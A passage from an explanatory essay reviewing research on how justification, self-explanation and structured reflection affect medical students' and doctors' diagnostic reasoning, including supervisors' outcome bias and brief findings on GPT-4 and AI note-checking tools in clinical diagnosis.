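The forecasters who answered for their method did write more useful explanations, and other people made better forecasts after reading them. A doctor's explanation could similarly help the colleague who takes over the patient, even if it didn't improve the doctor's own diagnosis.

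Researchers often hold people responsible for results by paying them for correct answers, which makes it hard to separate the effects of accountability and money. Ferdinand Vieider tested the two separately in *Separating Real Incentives and Accountability* (2011). People who expected to justify a choice were less likely to change it when the wording changed. Payment did not have this effect, though it alone made people less inclined to gamble when they faced losses. LeBoeuf and Shafir's students, who only had to write a brief explanation, were as susceptible to wording as the other students. This fits the idea that having an audience matters more than giving reasons, though the two experiments differed in other ways.

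### Defending a diagnosis to a supervisor

There is little direct evidence from medicine. None of the experiments described here had doctors diagnose cases both with and without expecting to defend their diagnoses to a colleague. The closest is Ruscio's *The role of complex thought in clinical prediction*, in which 112 people made predictions from clinical information. Expecting to justify themselves made their confidence more appropriate under some conditions, but was unrelated to their accuracy. The gain in accuracy that Tetlock and Kim found may therefore not carry over to clinical work.

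Ordinary supervision also meets few of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. A resident has usually reached a diagnosis before she presents the patient, often to a consultant whose preferences she knows. Even a consultant who means to judge her reasoning may judge the result instead.

van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, tested this with 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners in Rotterdam. Each read six invented cases in which a resident settled on one diagnosis without considering or testing for another. In one case, much like that of the man back from Singapore, the resident treated a breathless patient for pneumonia and never thought of a pulmonary embolism. Each case had two versions, identical except for the ending. In one the patient recovered, and in the other the patient got worse because the resident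 had missed the diagnosis.

| | Patient recovered | Patient got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for the resident (1 to 10, pass mark 6) | 6.26 | 5.25 |
| Critical comments per case | 1.80 | 2.35 |
| Favourable comments per case | 2.31 | 2.28 |

The same reasoning received a passing grade on average when the patient recovered and a failing grade when the patient did not. The bias could also help residents, since one who never considered an embolism could pass because the patient happened to have pneumonia.

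Nearly all of the comments (97 per cent) concerned the resident's reasoning and not the outcome. A resident who read them would probably have believed that the supervisor had judged only how she reached the diagnosis, and the supervisors may have believed this too. They scored each resident again after writing their comments, and the scores didn't change, so explaining their judgement did not reduce the bias.

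Real injuries seem to have a similar influence. Van Sassen and colleagues cite a 1991 study by Caplan in which reviewers judged a patient's care inadequate more often when the injury was permanent than when it was temporary.

If supervisors judge reasoning by its result, residents have less reason to explain themselves candidly. Suppose a resident writes, "Embolism possible but unlikely, so no scan." If the patient recovers, the note will probably attract no attention. If he turns out to have an embolism, the note will show that she thought of the right diagnosis and decided not to test for it. She may learn to order a scan for every such patient, or to leave out her doubts, which are what a colleague most needs to know. This is a guess about how residents would respond, because van Sassen and colleagues studied only the supervisors.

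According to van Sassen and colleagues, warning reviewers not to let the outcome influence them has not worked. They don't recommend hiding the outcome either, because bad outcomes prompted more criticism, and criticism was usually more specific than praise. Instead, they suggest separating the score from the comments. A supervisor could score a resident's reasoning on the day the resident sees the patient, before anyone knows the outcome, and add comments once it is clear.

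## Does practice in explaining diagnoses carry over to later cases?

Explaining a diagnosis may help people diagnose later cases, even if it doesn't improve the diagnosis they are explaining. In two experiments, students who practised explaining symptoms or weighing rival diagnoses did no better than others during practice, but diagnosed some kinds of new cases more accurately a week later. It is less clear whether they had learned to reason more carefully or just knew more about the diseases they had practised on.

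To measure learning, researchers hold a practice session, wait a week or two, and then give everyone the same new cases without a prompt. A trial that scores only the current case can't detect a benefit on later cases, so the disappointing results in Dublin and Hamilton don't rule one out.

### Explaining symptoms to oneself

Self-explanation means explaining material to oneself, usually aloud, while learning it. In a study by Michelene Chi and her colleagues, a pupil read that the septum divides the heart lengthwise into two sides, and remarked that it was like a wall that kept the blood from getting mixed up. The text hadn't mentioned mixing, so the pupil had inferred this. Making such inferences and noticing what one doesn't understand both seem to help people learn much more than paraphrasing the text does.

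Chamberland (2014), in *Self-explanation fosters clinical reasoning among medical students*, applied self-explanation to diagnosis. A student might ask herself why a clot in the lung makes the pulse race. That question is about how the disease works, whereas asking why she thinks the patient has a clot is about whether the evidence supports the diagnosis.

Chamberland and her colleagues tested this with 36 third-year students in Sherbrooke, Canada. The students diagnosed four cases of jaundice, which they had rarely met in their training, four of heart failure, which they knew better, and four others included to disguise the study's purpose. Half the students explained each case to themselves aloud. Nobody told them whether their explanations were right. A week later, all 36 diagnosed new, harder cases in silence.

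| Average score for the diagnosis (out of 8) | Self-explanation | No self-explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Practice, jaundice | 5.56 | 5.61 |
| Practice, heart failure | 6.61 | 6.56 |
| A week later, jaundice | 4.28 | 3.28 |
| A week later, heart failure | 4.94 | 5.28 |

Self-explanation made no difference during practice. A week later, its effect differed significantly between the two topics, with an apparent gain only for jaundice. That gain, one point out of eight, was not quite significant (p = 0.069), but it was significant when the researchers also counted the students' supporting arguments and alternative diagnoses (p = 0.036).

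Both groups had to write two arguments for each diagnosis during practice. The comparison group was therefore already answering a short justification prompt, so the advantage of self-explanation must have come from something else. Chamberland suggests that students used their knowledge of the body to connect the symptoms, which gave them a more coherent picture of each disease. An analysis of seven students' recordings fits this idea, because the students made more inferences about biological mechanisms on the jaundice cases than on the heart failure cases. They also made more mistakes on the jaundice cases.

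Students who explained aloud practised one at a time with a researcher, while the others practised together in a room. The researcher's presence may have kept the first group more attentive. But closer attention should also have helped with heart failure, where students were still losing about three points out of eight, and the first group showed no benefit there.

In a later experiment, students learned more when they also learned the correct diagnoses. Chamberland, Setrakian and colleagues (2019), in *Does providing the correct diagnosis as feedback after self-explanation improve medical students*, had 94 students explain four jaundice cases to themselves. Some were then told the correct diagnoses and had a minute and a half per case to review their thinking. A week later, these students scored about 90 per cent on new patients with the same diseases, compared with 82 per cent for the others.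 The two groups did not differ significantly on jaundice with other causes.

Hearing other people explain the same cases has had mixed results. In *Does medical students' diagnostic performance improve by observing examples of self-explanation* (2014), 53 students practised self-explanation, and some also heard examples from fellow students or experts. Chamberland describes the added benefit of hearing the examples as limited in a thesis. In a later experiment by Chamberland, Mamede and colleagues, students did better on different cases if they heard residents' explanations and answered questions that made them engage with what they heard.

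Students who practised self-explanation in groups later did slightly worse on new cases than students who practised proposing and testing diagnoses. Al Rumayyan, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching clinical reasoning through hypothetico-deduction is (slightly) better than self-explanation*, divided 88 second-year students in Riyadh into groups of about six. The self-explanation groups saw whole cases and discussed how the disease had produced the symptoms. The other groups saw each case in stages, suggested possible diagnoses and said what information they would need to test them. A week later, students from the self-explanation groups averaged 0.17 out of 1 on new heart cases, and the other students averaged 0.22.

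Both scores are very low, probably because the students hadn't yet seen any patients. They were explaining to one another as well as to themselves. Chamberland notes that people who explain to others mostly talk about what they understand best, whereas people who explain to themselves tend to focus on what they don't understand. The Riyadh result therefore doesn't contradict hers, but it suggests that the method may lose its advantage in an ordinary tutorial.

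### Practising with findings for and against

Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2014), in *How can students' diagnostic competence benefit most from practice with clinical cases?*, tested whether structured reflection has a delayed effect too. In three groups, 110 fourth-year students practised on the same cases. One group used structured reflection, one gave a single diagnosis and one listed several possible diagnoses. The groups did equally well during practice. A week later, the students diagnosed new patients, some with the diseases from the practice cases and others with related diseases that would have been plausible alternatives in those cases.

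| Practice task | Practised diseases, a week later (0 to 1) | Related diseases, a week later (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Structured reflection | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| List of possible diagnoses | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Single diagnosis | 0.36 | 0.32 |

The reflection group did significantly better than the other two groups on both kinds of case. It scored nearly twice as high on the practised diseases as students who had given a single diagnosis. The improvement on related diseases makes sense, because a student who considers an embolism as an alternative to pneumonia has to recall what an embolism looks like.

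The researchers found no significant difference between the students who listed several diagnoses and those who gave only one. But on the practised diseases, the students who listed several scored 0.15 higher, and the gap between them and the reflection group was only slightly larger, at 0.16. Naming alternatives may therefore account for part of the benefit.

Students may also learn more if someone else chooses the alternative diagnoses. Mamede, Figueiredo-Soares and colleagues (2019), in *Fostering novice students' diagnostic ability*, had 80 third-year students practise structured reflection on nine cases. One group had to think of its own alternatives, another received a table with the alternatives filled in, and a third studied completed tables. Two weeks later, the groups averaged 0.41, 0.58 and 0.54 respectively on new cases of the same diseases. Only the difference between the first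 two groups was significant.

A student who thinks of an implausible alternative spends her time comparing the wrong diseases, and supplying the alternatives prevents this. Ibiapina, Mamede and Moura also found, in *Effects of free, cued and modelled reflection on medical students' diagnostic competence*, that fifth- and sixth-year students learned more with guidance than without it, and that studying completed examples took less effort. The same was true in *Adding guidance to deliberate reflection improves medical student's diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment with 142 students. But all three groups of third-year students did extremely badly on related diseases, although all had practised reflection. The benefit of reflection for other diseases may depend on students knowing more than these did.

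Reflection could also have a delayed effect by showing students what they need to study. Omnicuris (2026), a medical education site, describes research by Frewin and colleagues in which students found gaps in their knowledge as they filled in reflection tables, and a week between sessions is long enough to look things up. However, Chamberland's two groups reported similar opportunities to learn about the topics between sessions. In the experiment with three groups of third-year students, about the same proportion of each group said they had studied the diseases. Extra study is unlikely to explain the differences in those two experiments.

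### No clear gain with virtual patients

*Learning to diagnose accurately through virtual patients* found no significant benefit from practising reflection. The 121 students in Munich questioned patients played by actors in short videos, instead of reading a complete case. They diagnosed three patients during practice. Two groups also had a little over four minutes per case to reflect, either halfway through or at the end.

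Students who had reflected at the end later averaged 0.44 on new patients, compared with 0.37 for those who had reflected halfway and 0.34 for those who hadn't reflected. The researchers had recruited enough students to detect a medium-sized benefit, but the test was crude because each student's score depended on just two diagnoses. They had to drop a third case because almost nobody got it right.

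This result may differ from those of the other experiments for several reasons. The researchers think that collecting information step by step may already make students reflect, which would leave less for a separate exercise to add. They also tested the students straight after practice, whereas other experiments found benefits a week or more later. And every student, including those who didn't reflect, watched an expert explain the solution after each practice case. If students learn a lot from these explanations, four minutes of reflection may add little.

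The expert videos seem the most likely reason, because the 110 students who practised in the other experiment differed only in what they did with each case. Teachers normally tell students the answer, so the Munich experiment may be closer to an ordinary course. But combining reflection with feedback can work well. *Transformation and articulation of clinical data to understand students' clinical reasoning*, a review, describes a dermatology course in which students who practised on written cases with reflection and immediate feedback scored 7.5 on average, while those who had a lecture and time in a clinic scored 5.7. The first group got practice, reflection and feedback together, so it is unclear how much reflection contributed.

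### A habit, or knowledge of particular diseases?

Most of the evidence fits the view that practice mainly teaches students about the diseases in the practice cases, which would limit the benefit to those diseases and others like them. Self-explanation about jaundice helped with jaundice, and structured reflection helped with practised diseases and their plausible alternatives. If practice instead created a habit of looking for contrary evidence, it should help with any disease, but residents in Brazil who had practised comparing causes of jaundice were still misled by cases of diarrhoea.

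Some evidence suggests that practice can also build a habit of reflection. In *Teaching medical students to apply deliberate reflection* (2024), 119 students solved cases with or without structured reflection. A week later, they all solved six new cases without instructions to reflect. Each case fitted two diagnoses equally well, but some findings fitted only one of them. After giving one diagnosis, the students wrote down everything they could remember about the case.

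Participants who had practised reflection remembered more of the findings that pointed to the diagnosis they hadn't given. This suggests they had paid more attention to evidence for the alternative without being told to. It doesn't show that they would have made fewer mistakes, because the two diagnoses were equally likely.

Kuhn, Mamede and colleagues (2022), in *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, tried to train general practice residents in deliberate reflection by having them explain it to others. One group studied three completed examples, then recorded two videos for an imaginary colleague, one explaining the steps and one applying them to a case. A comparison group spent the time diagnosing cases. One to three weeks later, 56 residents diagnosed four new cases while thinking aloud.

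| | Taught the procedure | Only diagnosed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (0 to 1) | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Share of thoughts about contrary evidence, missing findings or alternatives | 31% | 29% |
| Seconds per case | 261 | 271 |

None of these differences was significant. Of the 17 residents whose videos could be analysed, 11 described the procedure perfectly, so most of the residents had understood it, but they didn't seem to reason differently afterwards. The same research group had already failed to teach the procedure through worked examples alone.

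Kuhn and colleagues suggest that the residents may have been reflecting already. Their teachers said they always expected trainees to come up with several diagnoses, and the test cases were difficult. Thinking aloud might also have made both groups more careful, although people who think aloud without having to explain themselves usually perform much as they do in silence. Also, 43 of the 99 residents who came to the first session didn't complete the second, which left a small trial that could easily have missed a modest improvement.

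Perhaps both the students and the residents learned the procedure, but only the students needed it. It may also be that the students' better memory for contrary evidence was not strong enough to affect their diagnoses. To find out, researchers would need to test students on diseases unrelated to those they had practised on, and measure both how they reason and whether their diagnoses are right.

### Knowing when to reflect

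A habit of reflection is useful mainly if doctors can tell which cases need it, and they may not be good at this. Kuhn and colleagues cite research in which physicians often misjudged how difficult a case was, and the students in Costa Filho and colleagues' study remained far too confident about the hardest images.

On the first three cases, the students who had practised reflection also remembered more findings that supported their own diagnosis than those who had not. The researchers then told the 119 students that the next three cases would be difficult, and on those cases the two groups no longer differed in how many supporting findings they remembered. The warning may have led the untrained students to examine the cases more closely. If so, they already knew how to be more careful and needed a reason to do it. Doctors rarely get such a warning before they see a patient.

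Students may be better at judging which topics they find difficult. Chamberland's students rated their confidence in diagnosing jaundice at 5.3 out of 10 and heart failure at 6.3, and they scored lower on jaundice. But they gave these ratings just after the test, so they may have just noticed that the jaundice cases were harder. Still, a rule such as "list the findings for and against whenever you see jaundice" might be easier to follow than "reflect whenever you might be wrong".

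Teachers can avoid the problem by deciding in advance when students will reflect. Chamberland, Mamede and colleagues (2020), in *A layered analysis of self-explanation and structured reflection to support clinical reasoning*, describe how the medical school in Sherbrooke does this. Students have ten sessions over their first two years, each with three difficult cases. They first explain a case to themselves aloud, then compare three diagnoses in a table, and finally see a completed table. Each case takes up to half an hour, so the programme takes up to about 15 hours. The article explains why the two methods might complement each other, since explaining a case links symptoms to biology and comparing diagnoses distinguishes similar diseases, but it doesn't test whether students who do both become better diagnosticians.

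### What can a teacher learn from written reasons?

A written explanation may help a teacher even if it doesn't help the student who writes it, because a student can reach the right diagnosis for the wrong reasons. Braun, Borrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Guessing right*, measured how often this happens by having 148 students in Munich diagnose 15 simulated patients and justify each final diagnosis. The students made 1,135 correct diagnoses. The researchers judged 92 per cent of the explanations for these right and 7 per cent wrong. In the other 1 per cent, the students said they had guessed.

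About one in 14 correct diagnoses therefore came with a mistake in the explanation, which a teacher who marked only the diagnosis would have missed. Half of these mistakes came from not understanding how the disease works, and 30 per cent from misreading tests such as heart tracings. Mistakes were most common in a case of heart failure, where only 70 per cent of the explanations for correct diagnoses were right.

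Braun and colleagues treat a wrong explanation as a sign of a faulty diagnostic process, but the students wrote their reasons after choosing a diagnosis, so they may have recognised the disease correctly and then invented a bad reason. The figure for guesses is probably too low, because the researchers counted a guess only if the student admitted it. Even so, a teacher who sees from an explanation that a student has misunderstood a heart tracing can correct the mistake before it leads to a wrong diagnosis.

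Students score much lower when the grading also requires them to mention all the important evidence. In *Deliberate practice of diagnostic clinical reasoning reveals low performance*, Staal, Waechter and colleagues (2023) followed 121 first- and second-year students in North Dakota through 10 or 11 online cases. For each possible diagnosis, the students marked which findings made it more or less likely. Experts had decided which findings the students needed to include. The students averaged 7.45 out of 10 for the final diagnosis but 3.9 for justification.

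Participants marked findings as supporting a diagnosis 7.7 times as often as they marked them as counting against it. The imbalance was as large for wrong diagnoses as for correct ones. Like most people who give reasons, they looked mainly for support, even when the form had a place for contrary evidence. They also used the physical examination less than the patient's history or test results.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a student reasoned badly. A student who recognises pneumonia from three findings and doesn't bother to mark the other ten loses points. The students could also work together and use textbooks or the internet, which may have made it easier to find the diagnosis than to complete the form.

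The students' justification scores rose from 3.13 on the first case to 4.40 on the last, but their scores for the final diagnosis didn't improve significantly. They received detailed feedback after every case, so they may have learned what the markers wanted. They were also attending medical school throughout, and the study had no comparison group, so ordinary teaching could explain some or all of the rise.

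Researchers have adapted the table from structured reflection to score qualified doctors as well. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians up to six cases. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with findings for and against them, chose the most likely and proposed next steps. Half could use GPT-4, an AI language model, and the others had only their usual resources, such as medical websites. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

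That trial took place in late 2023, and developers have since released much stronger models. A later study in Nairobi was more encouraging. According to Sketchy, a company that sells medical teaching materials, AI software in primary care clinics alerted clinicians to inconsistencies as they wrote their notes, and these clinicians did better than a comparison group at every stage of diagnosis. They also needed fewer alerts over time, which suggests they were learning from the software.
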